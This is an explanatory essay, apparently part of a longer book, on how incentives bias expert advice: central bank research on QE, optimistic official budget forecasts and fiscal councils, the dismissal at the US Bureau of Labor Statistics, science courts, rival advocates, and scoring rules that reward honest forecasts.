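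The comparison with seismology is imperfect. A seismologist knows that the big earthquake happened, but an unusually large estimate of QE's effect could come from the best paper in the sample or the most mistaken one. Its popularity with central bankers does not settle which, although a governor who quotes a flattering study does make it more influential.

Their argument works better for the narrower question of whether a typical central bank economist differs from a typical academic. Robust regression is the better tool for that question because a few extreme papers should not determine the answer. But those papers have to be counted when judging whether the research that reaches governors and newspapers makes QE look stronger than outside research does, since they are the ones governors quote.

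The rejoinder also compared the two groups' estimates at 152 points across the range, matching low estimates with low ones and high with high. Central bankers' estimates were larger at 151 of these points, and the gap tended to be widest among the highest estimates. However, the gap was not significant at most points, and the comparisons are far from 152 separate tests because they all draw on the same few dozen papers.

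### Ties on both sides

Almost everyone in this dispute has worked for a central bank. Fabo worked at the National Bank of Slovakia, where Pástor, a professor at the University of Chicago, sat on the board. Jančoková worked at the ECB, which published the 2021 study in its working paper series under the usual disclaimer. Of the four people who reported that central bankers present QE too favorably, only Kempf, then also at Chicago, had no central bank post, and at least two central banks let the other three publish.

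The study's language softened between drafts. The 2020 draft had the subtitle "Conflicts of Interest in Economic Research", and its abstract used the phrase "inherent conflict of interest". The 2021 version dropped both phrases but kept the main figures. Referees may have asked for the change, or the authors may have decided they could not prove the charge. An outsider cannot tell these reasons from deference to an employer, and the same problem arises when interpreting the wording of the 54 abstracts.

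Martin Weale served from 2010 to 2016 on the Bank of England committee that sets interest rates, and Tomasz Wieladek spent seven years at the Bank before moving to investment firms. They disclose that the sample includes a 2016 paper they wrote together at the Bank, and others by Wieladek. The joint paper's peak effect on output is one of the five largest. Their reply therefore defends central bank researchers with methods that can reduce the weight of their own work, even though their critics insist that the work deserves full weight. Knowing the researchers' employers does little to settle the statistical dispute, but anyone can repeat the calculations because the original team published its data.

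### Which group is nearer the truth

Even a large and certain gap between the two groups' estimates would not show who was wrong. If the true peak effect on output were 0.28 per cent, central bankers would be right on average and everyone else's estimates would be too low. If it were 0.05 per cent, both groups' estimates would be too high. In terms of the flood-wall model, the study estimates the difference between the two biases but not the size of either. Fabo and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that central banks may know their own policies best, much as a drug company knows its own drug.

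Academics also have an incentive that could bias their findings. Journals prefer significant results to null ones, so a university economist has a reason to find that QE had an effect. This should raise academic estimates, which makes it harder to attribute their lower figures to ambition. One central banker suggested to the researchers that academics might build their reputations on the sensational claim that vast spending achieved nothing. The researchers doubt this because papers that found larger effects were more likely to be published in journals, and because the gap between central bank and academic estimates was wider among senior authors than among junior ones who still needed tenure.

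Recruitment could produce the whole gap without any pressure. People who believe that policy works may prefer to join a central bank, while sceptics stay at universities, and each group then gets comments on its drafts from colleagues who agree with it. Fabo and colleagues have no evidence for or against this. If recruitment is the cause, banning managers from reviewing papers would not remove the bias.

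A larger study of ordinary interest-rate policy makes a general bias among central bankers look less likely. Enzinger, Gechert and colleagues (2025), in *The overstated effects of conventional monetary policy on output and prices*, collected 4,871 estimates from 409 studies. Their policy brief, *Interest rate hikes are less powerful in reducing inflation than conventional wisdom*, reports that papers with central bank authors found about the same average effects as other papers, and notes that this differs from the QE result. The project does not replicate the QE study, because the policies differ. Changing interest rates is routine, whereas QE was new and contested, and central banks had more need to show that it worked.

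Central bankers and academics can agree and still both overestimate how much a rise in interest rates reduces output, so comparing the two groups catches only the errors they do not share. Enzinger and colleagues found that researchers in general tend to report the significant falls in output and prices that theory predicts and to leave out results that look odd. After correcting for this, they put the average peak fall in output from a one-percentage-point rise in interest rates at about 0.25 per cent, and think a fall of more than 0.5 per cent unlikely. A simple average of the estimates in the literature, without the correction, is about 1 per cent.

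### Letting outsiders look

Some institutions have asked outsiders to examine their research. In 2016 the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, commissioned a review from Franklin Allen, Charles Bean and José De Gregorio. They reported that its work tended to be "slanted to support the 'house view'", especially on monetary policy. Bean had been a deputy governor of the Bank of England and De Gregorio had run Chile's central bank, so their verdict is hard to dismiss as academic prejudice. In 2006 a panel including the economists Abhijit Banerjee and Angus Deaton had found that the World Bank gave great prominence to its own favourable research and ignored unfavourable research.

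Weale and Wieladek note that two reports on QE drew on the comparison of central bankers and academics, one by the House of Lords in 2021 and one by the Bank of England's Independent Evaluation Office. The office can question the staff who ran QE and see their papers, as Lippmann's investigators would have done, but despite its name it is part of the Bank.

A central bank could borrow sequential unmasking from DNA work. Managers could review a QE study's question, data and method before anyone does the analysis, and promise to release the result whatever it is. Enzinger and colleagues similarly registered their analysis plan in advance. Managers could still stop a badly designed study, but they could no longer stop one because it found that QE had little effect.

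## Budget forecasts and official statistics: when politicians bend the numbers

Unlike research on quantitative easing, a budget forecast can be checked against the outcome, because the amount the government borrowed is eventually known. The danger is also the opposite of the one in central banks, because in many countries the forecasters answer directly to politicians.

Politicians like optimistic forecasts because they make tax rises and spending cuts look unnecessary. In 2001 the White House predicted budget surpluses of nearly $5 trillion over ten years, which helped it persuade Congress to cut taxes. The ten-year outlook soon changed to a deficit of about $5 trillion, according to Frankel's *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (2011). One large error is weak evidence of bias, though, since any forecaster can be unlucky.

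### Telling bias from bad luck

A forecast error is the forecast minus the outcome, so a positive error for economic growth means the forecaster was too optimistic.

| Year | Actual growth | Ann's forecast | Ann's error | Ben's forecast | Ben's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 3.5% | +1.5 | 2.5% | +0.5 |
| 2 | 3.0% | 1.0% | −2.0 | 3.4% | +0.4 |
| 3 | 0.5% | 2.5% | +2.0 | 1.1% | +0.6 |
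| 4 | 1.5% | 0.0% | −1.5 | 2.0% | +0.5 |
| 5 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0.0 | 3.0% | +0.5 |

If we ignore the plus and minus signs, Ann misses by 1.4 percentage points on average and Ben by only 0.5, so Ben is much more accurate. But if we keep the signs, Ann's errors average zero, so she is unbiased, while Ben's still average 0.5 because he is always too optimistic.

Ben's small errors add up, so after five years the economy is about 2.5 per cent smaller than he predicted, and a government that planned its spending around his figures is short of tax revenue. Ann's forecasts would have caused alarm in some years, but her errors would have roughly cancelled out.

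Real forecasters are harder to judge because their errors are large and uneven. In Frankel's data, growth forecasts made a year ahead typically miss by about two percentage points. With errors that size, the average of *n* forecasts is uncertain by about 2/√*n* points, and statisticians usually want a bias to be twice as large as its uncertainty before they rule out luck. Detecting a bias of 0.5 points would therefore take 64 years of annual forecasts. Economists pool forecasts from many countries to get around this, but a worldwide recession affects most countries at once, so 33 countries in one year provide less evidence than 33 separate years would.

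Even a clear bias may be an honest mistake. To look for signs that someone's interest is behind it, researchers can check whether forecasters with no stake in the answer show the same bias, and whether the bias is larger when politicians have more to gain from good news.

### Optimism in 33 countries

Frankel collected official forecasts from 33 countries, 26 of them European, and compared them with what happened. On average, governments were too optimistic about growth and their budgets, and the further ahead they forecast, the more optimistic they were.

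| Average optimism | One year ahead | Two years ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget balance, % of GDP | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Growth, percentage points | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.8 |

American and British budget forecasts for three years ahead were too optimistic by around 3 per cent of GDP, about the size of those countries' average deficits. In effect, both governments kept predicting that the deficit would disappear, but it did not. Frankel suggests that distant years leave more room for wishful thinking because they are more uncertain.

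Bad luck may explain part of the three-year figure. Many of the European countries' three-year records run only from 2001 to 2009, so the financial crisis, which hardly anyone predicted, has a large effect on them. But Frankel also cites evidence that doesn't depend on the crisis. Masahiro Ashiya found that Japan's official growth forecasts were 0.7 percentage points too high 16 months ahead, and significantly less accurate than private ones.

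Governments were also more optimistic in booms. When output was 3 per cent above its long-run trend, the three-year budget forecast was too optimistic by roughly an extra 0.9 per cent of GDP. Governments can save most easily in a boom, but they will see no need to if they expect it to last. Some of this pattern could be hindsight, since 2007 looks much more like a boom when the data also include 2009. Frankel found extra optimism in slumps too, as officials seemed to expect booms to last and slumps to end soon.

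### Rules that reward a rosy forecast

Many economists recommend deficit rules to curb overspending. The Stability and Growth Pact, for example, is supposed to keep the deficits of countries that use the euro below 3 per cent of GDP. Instead of cutting spending to meet such a rule, a government can forecast that growth will bring the deficit down.

Frankel concludes that the pact made forecasts worse. On average, euro countries' budget forecasts were more optimistic than other countries' at all three horizons, but the difference was statistically significant only at two years. Their optimism was more clearly linked to booms. For each 1 per cent by which output exceeded its trend, euro countries' two- and three-year forecasts were too optimistic by about another 0.5 per cent of GDP, compared with a little under 0.3 for the whole sample. However, Frankel's regression has no separate term for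 booms outside the euro area, so it does not directly test whether the link was stronger in euro countries.

A later paper, *Overoptimistic Official Forecasts in the Eurozone and Fiscal Rules*, gives stronger evidence. Euro governments that were within the 3 per cent deficit cap when they made a forecast were no more biased than governments elsewhere. The extra optimism came from those already breaking the cap, which had the most to explain. Their bias was smaller where an independent body produced the budget forecasts. Honest error is a possible explanation for the optimism, since countries with large deficits are often in a slump and forecasters of all kinds expect slumps to end. But if everyone were making the same honest mistake, changing who made the forecast should have made little difference.

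Political interests can also make forecasts too pessimistic. Frankel cites work on Canada, which underestimated its deficits in the late 1980s and early 1990s and then overestimated them from 1994 to 2004. By then the government had promised a balanced budget, and pessimistic forecasts made it less likely to miss that target.

### Chile's expert panels

Chile depends heavily on copper, whose price swings widely. Since 2000 its government has had to set a target for the structural budget balance, the balance it would have if output and the copper price were at their long-run levels. It may run a larger deficit than the target only when output or the copper price is below trend. When they are above trend, it must save the extra revenue.

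A finance minister who could decide what counts as the trend could easily get round Chile's budget rule by calling a record copper price normal and spending the whole windfall. Chile therefore leaves that judgement to two panels of experts, which meet in the middle of each year. One estimates how far output is from its trend, and the other estimates the medium-term copper price. Frankel's *A Solution to Fiscal Procyclicality* argues that these panels were the key innovation, more than the rule itself. Elected politicians still decide what to tax and how to spend the money.

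Chile saved most of its windfall when copper prices rose between 2003 and 2008. Saving the money was so unpopular that the government's poll ratings fell very low. In the 2009 world recession, the government had money to spend, and the president and her finance minister became the most popular officials since the return of democracy.

Chile's official forecasts did not show the usual optimism. One year ahead, they underestimated growth by an average of 0.8 percentage points and the budget balance by 1.4 per cent of GDP. These averages cover 1977 to 2009, and more than two thirds of those years came before the panels existed, so the panels cannot explain the whole record. The forecasts were still biased, since the average error in the budget balance was seven times as large as the usual optimistic error at that horizon, in the opposite direction. Too much caution is less dangerous for public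 debt, but it can still mean that people pay higher taxes or go without services unnecessarily.

Frankel suggests strengthening the design by protecting panel members from dismissal, as many countries protect central bankers. He also warns that politicians can work around honest forecasters. For example, American politicians have passed tax cuts with expiry dates they did not intend to keep, because the Congressional Budget Office then had to assume in its baseline forecast that the cuts would end on schedule.

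### Do fiscal councils make forecasts more honest?

A fiscal council is an independent public body that monitors the government's budget plans, often by checking its forecasts or producing its own. By the end of 2016 there were 39 of them, and about two thirds had started after 2007, many because European law required them.

*Independent Fiscal Councils* (Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues, 2018) compares forecasts from European Union countries with and without a fiscal council. In countries with a council, forecasts of the primary balance (the budget balance before interest payments) were less optimistic by about 0.7 per cent of GDP, and growth forecasts were less optimistic by a little over 0.1 percentage points.

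This comparison could mislead, because a government that wants honest forecasts is more likely to create a council, and its forecasts might have been better anyway. Beetsma and colleagues therefore compared each country with itself before and after it had a council, while allowing for shocks that hit every country in the same year. The estimated reduction in budget optimism was still about 0.7 per cent of GDP, but it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The evidence on accuracy was slightly stronger. Budget forecast errors were about 1.1 per cent of GDP smaller when a country had a council, though this result is significant only at the 10 per cent level.

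Comparing a country with itself removes the effect of fixed differences between countries, such as a long tradition of careful budgeting. It cannot separate the effect of a council from the effect of a new government that decides to be more honest and sets up a council in the same year. The researchers therefore looked for something that made countries more likely to create a council but had no other effect on their forecasts. They tried euro membership and the share of old people in the population, among others, and found nothing suitable. Councils that governments created under outside pressure might give a fairer test, since those governments did not choose them freely, but there were too few to give a reliable answer.

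The same study gives stronger support to Frankel's suspicion of deficit rules than to councils. When a country's fiscal rules became stricter, its budget forecasts became more optimistic, and this result was highly significant.

*Does oversight pay off?* (Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia, 2026) studied a larger group of 55 countries in Europe and Latin America from 1998 to 2019. It estimated the effect of councils by using the fact that countries created them in different years. Errors in growth forecasts shrank within two years of a council's creation, and errors in revenue and spending forecasts shrank after four to five years. If governments were simply becoming more honest when they set up their councils, we might expect their budget forecasts to improve at once. The delay fits better with governments slowly learning that someone will expose a bad forecast, though a gradual reform of the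 finance ministry could produce the same pattern. Smaller errors also do not necessarily mean less bias, as the example of Ann and Ben shows.

A council may be less independent than it looks if it relies on the ministry for its information. *Fiscal forecast errors* (2013) found that even international agencies' forecasts can reflect the political bias of the governments they cover.

### The Office for Budget Responsibility

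Britain went further than most countries by setting up an outside body, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), in 2010 to produce its official forecasts. The Chancellor, Britain's finance minister, bases the budget on these forecasts. According to the OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2013), the aim was to persuade people that the forecast reflects "dispassionate professional judgement rather than politically motivated wishful thinking".

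For most of its existence, the OBR was nevertheless too optimistic about productivity, the amount workers produce per hour. Productivity had grown by about 2 per cent a year before the financial crisis and barely grew after it, but the OBR expected a recovery year after year. In March 2017 it forecast that trend growth would rise to 1.8 per cent by 2021, although growth had averaged 0.2 per cent over the previous five years, as Public Finance's *OBR budget revises down productivity growth forecast for UK* (2017) reports. That November it cut the figure to 1.2 per cent, according to the OBR's *Productivity growth long term* (2018). An economy that grows by 1.2 per cent a year instead of 1.8 is about 3 per cent smaller after five years and yields correspondingly less tax.

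The problem continued after the cut. The Resolution Foundation's *Trend setters* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the OBR's assumption was still about halfway between the averages for the decades before and after the crisis. The following month the OBR lowered its growth forecasts for 2026 onwards, citing weaker productivity, according to the BBC's *UK growth forecasts lowered from next year* (2025).

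These errors were convenient for every Chancellor. Britain's fiscal rules depend on forecasts several years ahead, and the OBR's forecasts at that range have been too optimistic. Its one-year forecasts have been slightly too pessimistic, underestimating growth by 0.4 percentage points on average, according to an OBR evaluation quoted by the financial news service MNI. We would expect this pattern from a captured forecaster, because the optimistic errors fall in the years that decide whether the government meets its rules.

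But forecasters outside government made the same errors. The evaluation quoted by MNI found that they were also too pessimistic about the near term and too optimistic about the medium term, even though they do not decide whether a Chancellor has met her rules. *The Missing Link*, from the independent National Institute of Economic and Social Research, agrees that most forecasters have been too optimistic about productivity since 2010, and attributes this largely to their habit of expecting growth to return to its old average. That assumption had worked well for decades and was reasonable in 2011. It was harder to defend by 2017, but outside forecasters were still making it.

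Shared error is therefore the better explanation, although the comparison cannot rule out a small bias as well. Outside forecasters may also follow the official forecast, which would make them a weaker check than they seem. If the error is shared, neither more insulation nor replacing the OBR's staff with other mainstream economists would have prevented it. Showing what happens if the usual assumption is wrong helps more. In its *Alternative scenarios for trend productivity*, the OBR admits that its past forecasts were too optimistic and works through a case in which productivity never recovers from its weakness.

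Independence seems to have improved the forecasts somewhat. An OBR official told a UK Parliament committee that, excluding the pandemic, the office's forecasts had tended to be more accurate and less biased than the Treasury's before 2010. But the OBR was assessing its own record, and the two bodies forecast different years. A fair comparison would have to treat the 2008 crash, which fell in the Treasury's period, the same way as the pandemic. Still, the law requires the OBR to assess its accuracy every year, and anyone can check its calculations against published figures.

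Those assessments also show how much politicians' decisions can contribute to forecast errors. In March 2024 the OBR forecast that the government would borrow £87 billion in 2024-25, but it borrowed £152 billion. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) attributes the gap to higher spending, partly because inflation and interest rates stayed high and partly because the autumn 2024 budget gave departments much more money. The OBR has to base its forecast on the government's stated policy. If a government announces tight spending plans it is unlikely to keep, an honest forecaster must still publish the flattering total, much as the Congressional Budget Office had to with the expiring tax cuts.

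### The dismissal at the Bureau of Labor Statistics

Politicians can also target the people who report what has already happened. On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics announced that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and cut its earlier estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. Within hours President Trump ordered the dismissal of the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer. He said the figures were "rigged" to make him and the Republicans look bad, but offered no evidence.

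The bureau makes large revisions every month, though they can look suspicious. It surveys about 121,000 employers and publishes a first estimate before all of them have replied. As late answers arrive, it checks its own work by publicly correcting that estimate.

The direction of the errors also counts against the accusation that the bureau rigged its numbers to make Trump look bad. A month earlier, it had reported 144,000 new jobs for May and 147,000 for June, and it now cut these to 19,000 and 14,000. For weeks, then, the errors had made Trump look better. He also accused McEntarfer of inflating job numbers before the 2024 election to help Kamala Harris. Yet in August 2024, less than three months before the vote, the bureau announced that it had probably overcounted the previous year's job growth by 818,000.

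William Beach, whom Trump had appointed commissioner in his first term, called the dismissal "totally groundless". He explained that the commissioner does not collect the figures and sees them only once they are finished. Beach and Erica Groshen, who ran the bureau under Barack Obama, joined a statement asking Congress to investigate.

The White House also had a more respectable argument. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, said that the president wanted his own people at the bureau to make the numbers more transparent and reliable. Fewer employers were answering the survey than in the past, and the large revisions caused problems for anyone who relied on the first estimate. An elected president is entitled to ask for better statistics. But the usual remedy for missing replies is more money and staff to chase them, and dismissing the commissioner on the day of a bad report gave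 her successors reason to think that publishing bad numbers could lose them their jobs. A commissioner serves a four-year term, but the law lets the president end it early.

The bureau's staff went on publishing bad news. In early September, under an acting commissioner, the bureau reported 22,000 new jobs for August and revised June to a loss of 13,000. Days later it estimated that it had overcounted job growth in the year to March 2025 by 911,000. The White House treated that as proof that the bureau was failing. But most of that year fell under Joe Biden, and the earlier figures again appeared to have overstated job growth under the president then in office.

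Trump's first choice to replace McEntarfer was E.J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation who had suggested suspending the monthly jobs report. Economists of both parties objected, and the White House withdrew his nomination at the end of September. In January 2026 Trump chose Brett Matsumoto, an economist at the bureau.

None of this shows that anyone has altered a figure. If someone began altering figures, the monthly revisions might reveal it, but the errors are so large that it could take years to be sure. Until then, people who see an unexpectedly good jobs report have a reason to doubt it that they did not have before August 2025, even if no one has altered it.

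## Setting experts against each other and paying them for accuracy

A government that distrusts an official forecast can dismiss the forecaster, but it can also hire a rival to look for mistakes or tie the forecaster's pay to accuracy. Scientists and economists have worked out both ideas in detail, but governments have seldom tried them.

### A court for scientific facts

In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an institution, which journalists called the science court, to settle disputed scientific facts before politicians decided what to do about them. *Science Court* (Jurs 2010) traces the idea to Kantrowitz's distrust of advisory committees, whose members often arrived with their minds made up and did not answer to the public. He wanted to separate the facts from the moral and political questions, separate the judges from the advocates, and publish the results. In 1975 he added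 cross-examination to the proposal.

President Gerald Ford's administration set up a task force under Kantrowitz, which published a detailed procedure in 1976. If an agency had to decide whether to ban a pesticide, for example, it would pay for a hearing. The organisers would choose an advocate for each side, much as a government chooses contractors. The judges would be scientists from neighbouring fields who could follow the argument but had not taken sides. Each advocate would submit factual claims, such as the dose at which the pesticide harms birds, and the other would accept or challenge each one. Accepted claims would go straight into the final report. The advocates would then argue over the rest and cross-examine each other.

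The judges would rule on the disputed claims where the evidence allowed and say which ones nobody could yet settle. They would take no position on a ban, and their findings would have no legal standing, as Banks (1980) notes in *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect*.

About 250 scientists, lawyers, officials and reporters discussed the plan in Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1976. Mazur (1993), who had served on the task force, reports in *The Science Court* that the anthropologist Margaret Mead came as the plan's best-known critic and ended up endorsing a trial. By January 1977 the leaders of 28 scientific organisations had also endorsed a trial. Jimmy Carter replaced Ford that month, and his White House had other priorities. Kantrowitz thought neither politicians nor scientists in Washington wanted to help create an institution they might not be able to control.

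### The power line and the fusion reactors

Minnesota came closest to holding a public hearing. Two utilities planned a 172-mile high-voltage line that would run diagonally across many farmers' fields. In March 1977 Governor Rudy Perpich proposed a science court on whether the line endangered health and safety. The farmers wanted the court to also consider whether the line was needed and where else it could go, and they wanted the governor to be the judge. He refused, and the court never met, as Physics Today's *US and Japan discuss joint fusion projects* (1978) reports.

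Mazur thinks people can separate facts from values, despite critics' warnings, because he and Kantrowitz had little trouble doing so in small trials at universities. For example, people could discuss whether leaked chemicals had made the residents of Love Canal, a polluted neighbourhood in New York State, ill without discussing how to help them. Someone could have isolated the health question in Minnesota too. But the physicist Barry Casper and the political scientist Paul Wellstone concluded from interviews that the farmers mainly objected to losing their land without their consent, so even an entirely honest ruling on health would not have addressed their main complaint.

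The political scientist Zeynep Pamuk would therefore drop the separation. In Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022), she suggests that scientists argue for two policies, such as a strict and a milder lockdown, before a randomly chosen jury of citizens, who would pick one. She thinks this would have helped early in the coronavirus pandemic, when leading American health officials all advised against masks and the public did not hear from scientists who disagreed. The officials lost trust when they later reversed their advice. Jurors would bring their politics with them, though, and she agrees that the public would need to understand science better. Students in an honors seminar described in the University of Minnesota's *Science Court Mission* already argue controversial cases before a citizen jury in mock trials.

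American energy officials used a related procedure in spring 1977 to compare 11 designs for fusion reactors. Each design had advocates, usually people who had helped to develop it, and critics who looked for its weak points. A panel of specialists then scored each design. James Decker, who chaired the steering committee, was generally pleased with the procedure. Some critics changed their minds about a design when its advocates produced convincing evidence, which a lawyer representing a client could not do. But Decker also said that some critics did not understand the role or take it seriously enough. Critics may not look very hard for flaws if they gain nothing by finding them.

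### Koppl's case against monopoly

Koppl (2021), in *Public health and expert failure*, defines an expert as anyone paid for an opinion and assumes that experts' motives are as mixed as other people's. Even honest experts make mistakes that are biased toward the results they want. An econometrician, for example, often checks an unwelcome result harder than a welcome one. Hiring experts of better character will not fix this, so someone who hopes for the opposite result has to do some of the checking.

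Koppl therefore blames bad advice mostly on monopoly. In his theory, the danger is greatest when an expert has no rivals and also decides for other people. In the flood-wall model, by contrast, a slightly biased engineer did less harm by deciding than by advising. But that model had only one engineer, and Koppl's first step would be to add a rival.

His main example is the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advised the British government during the pandemic. He concedes that a government body cannot contain a real market for advice, but thinks it can imitate one by making sure ministers hear several views from several disciplines. In *Cascading expert failure*, Murphy (2022) describes a mistake that competing advisers might have caught. The epidemic models behind SAGE's advice assumed that everyone was equally likely to meet and infect everyone else, although many people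 were keeping their distance before governments told them to. Murphy thinks the advice therefore probably overstated the benefits of restrictions. In his book *Expert Failure*, Koppl (2018) goes further and argues that new experts should be free to enter any field, which would mean loosening the licensing rules that keep them out.

Competition works in ordinary markets partly because customers bear the consequences of their own bad choices. Wagner (2019), in *Arrogance and Humility in the Governance of Human Interaction*, points out that in politics the winner of an election picks an expert for everybody. He adds that winning a debate before an audience doesn't establish that the winner was right.

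American courts already hear rival experts, and the experiment on forensic psychologists showed that working for opposite sides pushed apart the scores they gave. Hearing both experts can still help a judge by showing her that the score is open to dispute, but she then has to decide between two people who know more about the subject than she does.

### Why two advocates may cost less than one investigator

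In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) base their case for rivalry on the need to motivate investigators. Suppose a council can raise the speed limit on a road, lower it or leave it alone. An investigator might find evidence that the limit wastes drivers' time or that the road is dangerous. If only one kind of evidence turns up, the council should act on it. If both or neither turn up, it should leave the limit alone. Searching for either kind takes time and trouble that an investigator values at 10, and succeeds 40 per cent of the time. The council cannot see how hard anyone searched, so it can base pay only on its final decision.

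The council could pay a single investigator a bonus whenever the limit changes. If he makes one search, the chance of a change is 40 per cent. If he makes both, it rises only to 48 per cent, because the second search sometimes turns up evidence that cancels out the first. The second search costs him 10 and adds only eight percentage points to his chance of the bonus, so he will make it only if the bonus is at least 125. The council then expects to pay 60 for work that costs 20. If each search succeeded half the time, no bonus would be large enough, because the second search would not raise the chance of a change at all.

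The council could instead hire two people and pay one a bonus only if the limit goes up and the other only if it goes down. Each earns the bonus when his own search succeeds and his opponent's fails, which happens 24 per cent of the time. A bonus of about 42 makes searching worthwhile for both, and the council expects to pay 20 in total.

The single investigator also has a reason to hide evidence. If he finds both kinds, he earns nothing by reporting both and 125 by reporting one. An advocate would also hide evidence against his own cause, but his opponent is looking for it. *Partisan Advocates* extends the model to contracts in which pay can also depend on the information itself, and again finds that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents.

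### Rivals who want a draw, and rivals who agree

In the speed-limit example, the council changes nothing when the evidence conflicts, so anyone who wants to keep the current limit only needs the evidence to conflict. Cigarette makers spent decades paying for research and experts to keep the harm of smoking in doubt. The model leaves out the worst of this behavior because it assumes that advocates can hide evidence but not manufacture it.

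Kantrowitz (1995), in *The Separation of Facts and Values*, proposed that any scientist who addresses the public on policy should be ready to take questions from expert opponents. His own article shows why this might help, because it includes a truncated quotation that an opponent could have completed. To support his charge that climate scientists exaggerate, he quotes one of them, Stephen Schneider, on finding the right balance "between being effective and being honest". The quotation, which Kantrowitz took from another writer, leaves out the next sentence, in which Schneider said he hoped to be both.

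Mazur found some support for this approach when he refereed an exchange between scientists who had spent three years disagreeing about the health effects of power lines. When they first compared their claims directly, they found that they disagreed about much less than they had thought. In all his trials, existing data could not settle the claims still in dispute at the end. He concluded that a science court needs no judges, only a referee who helps both sides list what they agree and disagree about. But a company trying to spread doubt can cite the unsettled claims, so the list helps against such a company only if it also makes clear how narrow the remaining doubt is.

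The company could also refuse to take part. In Mazur's experience, the side losing the policy fight always wanted a hearing, while the winning side had little to gain and needed prodding. Kantrowitz had expected this difficulty, and said in a Physics Today news report headed *Funds per physicist drop at PhD-granting universities* (1976) that the first case would need an issue on which both sides genuinely wanted to be heard. He later told Physics Today that the energy officials had enough power to impose their procedure and the governor of Minnesota did not. Sometimes the threat of a hearing is enough. In 1977 John Bailar, the editor of a cancer journal, proposed a science court on routine breast x-rays and reported that the mere possibility pushed the medical societies into agreeing on guidelines.

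In a model similar to the flood-wall example, Krishna and Morgan (1999) show that consulting a second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but always helps if they are biased in opposite directions, unless both are extremists. A council whose engineer likes high walls should therefore look for a second expert who worries about the cost of concrete.

Koppl would counter a bias shared by a whole profession by recruiting rivals from other disciplines, who also have less to lose by offending its members. But these rivals may understand the subject less well, and Murphy expects specialists to dismiss criticism from outside their field. Murphy also cites a model by Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica in which competing experts may reveal nothing if they cannot disclose information about one another. Rivals therefore need access to each other's data, as Gujarat's back-checkers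 needed access to the chimneys.

### A payment that rewards honesty

If it will eventually become clear whether an expert was right, an employer can pay her for accuracy without hiring a rival. Under the best-known scoring rule, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950, a forecaster states a probability *q* that something will happen. She loses *k*(1 − *q*)² if it happens and *kq*² if it does not, where *k* sets the size of the penalties.

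If she believes the true probability is *p*, her expected loss is *pk*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*kq*², which equals *k*(*q* − *p*)² + *kp*(1 − *p*). Her report *q* doesn't affect the second term, which depends only on how uncertain the event is. The first term is zero if she reports exactly what she believes and positive otherwise, so she minimizes her expected loss by reporting honestly.

With *k* = 100 and a belief of 0.7, she loses 21 on average if she reports honestly, 22 if she reports 0.8, and 30 if she claims to be certain. Honesty is her best choice because the penalty squares the error. If she instead lost 100 times the plain distance between her forecast and the outcome, she would lose 42 on average by reporting honestly and only 30 by claiming to be certain, so she would claim to be certain.

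Now suppose she also gains from a high forecast, perhaps because her agency's budget grows when a threat looks likely. If a report of *q* brings her *s* × *q*, she will choose the *q* that makes *sq* − *k*(*q* − *p*)² as large as possible. Raising *q* slightly brings in *s* per unit and costs 2*k*(*q* − *p*), so she stops where these are equal:

*q* = *p* + *s*/(2*k*)

With *k* = 100 and *s* = 10, she adds 0.05, so she reports a belief of 0.70 as 0.75. The exaggeration earns her 0.50 and reduces her accuracy payment by 0.25.

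Her employer could cut the exaggeration to 0.005 by raising *k* to 1,000. But an honest forecaster who believed the probability was 0.7 would then lose 210 on average instead of 21, and would want a much larger fee to take the job.

A reader who knows *s* and *k* could also subtract 0.05 from the forecast. Subtracting failed with the flood-wall engineer because she could exaggerate without losing money. The forecaster loses money with every further exaggeration, so subtracting recovers her true belief, except near the ends of the scale. But outsiders seldom know *s*. For example, nobody can say how much a central bank economist expects to gain from a flattering estimate of her bank's policy.

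### Forecasts that nobody can score

Accuracy payments are less effective when the outcome won't be known for many years. If the forecaster discounts future money at 5 per cent a year, a penalty 30 years away matters less than a quarter as much to her as one today. With the same *s* and *k*, and the budget money arriving now, she would exaggerate by about 0.22 instead of 0.05. If the outcome is a century away, she will die before any penalty is due.

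Forecasts about several options are hard to reward properly, even when the results come quickly. Suppose a minister asks a forecaster how likely each of two job-training schemes is to succeed, and will fund the likelier one. The forecaster has no stake in either. She believes that scheme A has a 60 per cent chance and scheme B only 10 per cent. With *k* = 100, her average penalty for an honest forecast is 24 if the minister funds A but only 9 if he funds B, because B's failure is easier to predict. So she reports a 5 per cent chance for A. The minister funds B, it probably fails as she predicted, and nobody learns how A would have done.

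According to *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem is general. A decision-maker who relies on such forecasts cannot always identify and take the option he prefers if he uses a symmetric scoring rule, one that treats all outcomes alike.

Betting markets have the same weakness. In an example from *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, a manager hires whichever of two candidates has the higher market price, and bets on the other are voided. One trader knows that the market underrates candidate A but prices candidate B, who is stronger, about correctly, so he can profit only if the manager hires A. He bids A up to its correct price of $0.70 and pushes B below that. The manager hires A, and the trader's false bets on B cost him nothing because they are voided.

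One remedy is to make the choice partly random. The minister could fund the scheme with the better forecast 95 per cent of the time and the other scheme 5 per cent of the time. He would divide each penalty by the probability of the choice he made, so penalties after the unlikely choice would be multiplied by 20, which exactly offsets their rarity. A forecaster who falsely reported 5 per cent for scheme A would then expect to lose about 30 more than an honest one.

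This works only if the minister actually funds the worse-looking scheme one time in 20 and the forecaster believes he will. She must also accept a penalty of 1,805 if he funds scheme A after her false report and the scheme succeeds, whereas no ordinary penalty exceeds 100. A government might accept such a lottery for training schemes or the wording of tax letters, but it will not withhold a vaccine or start a war because of one.

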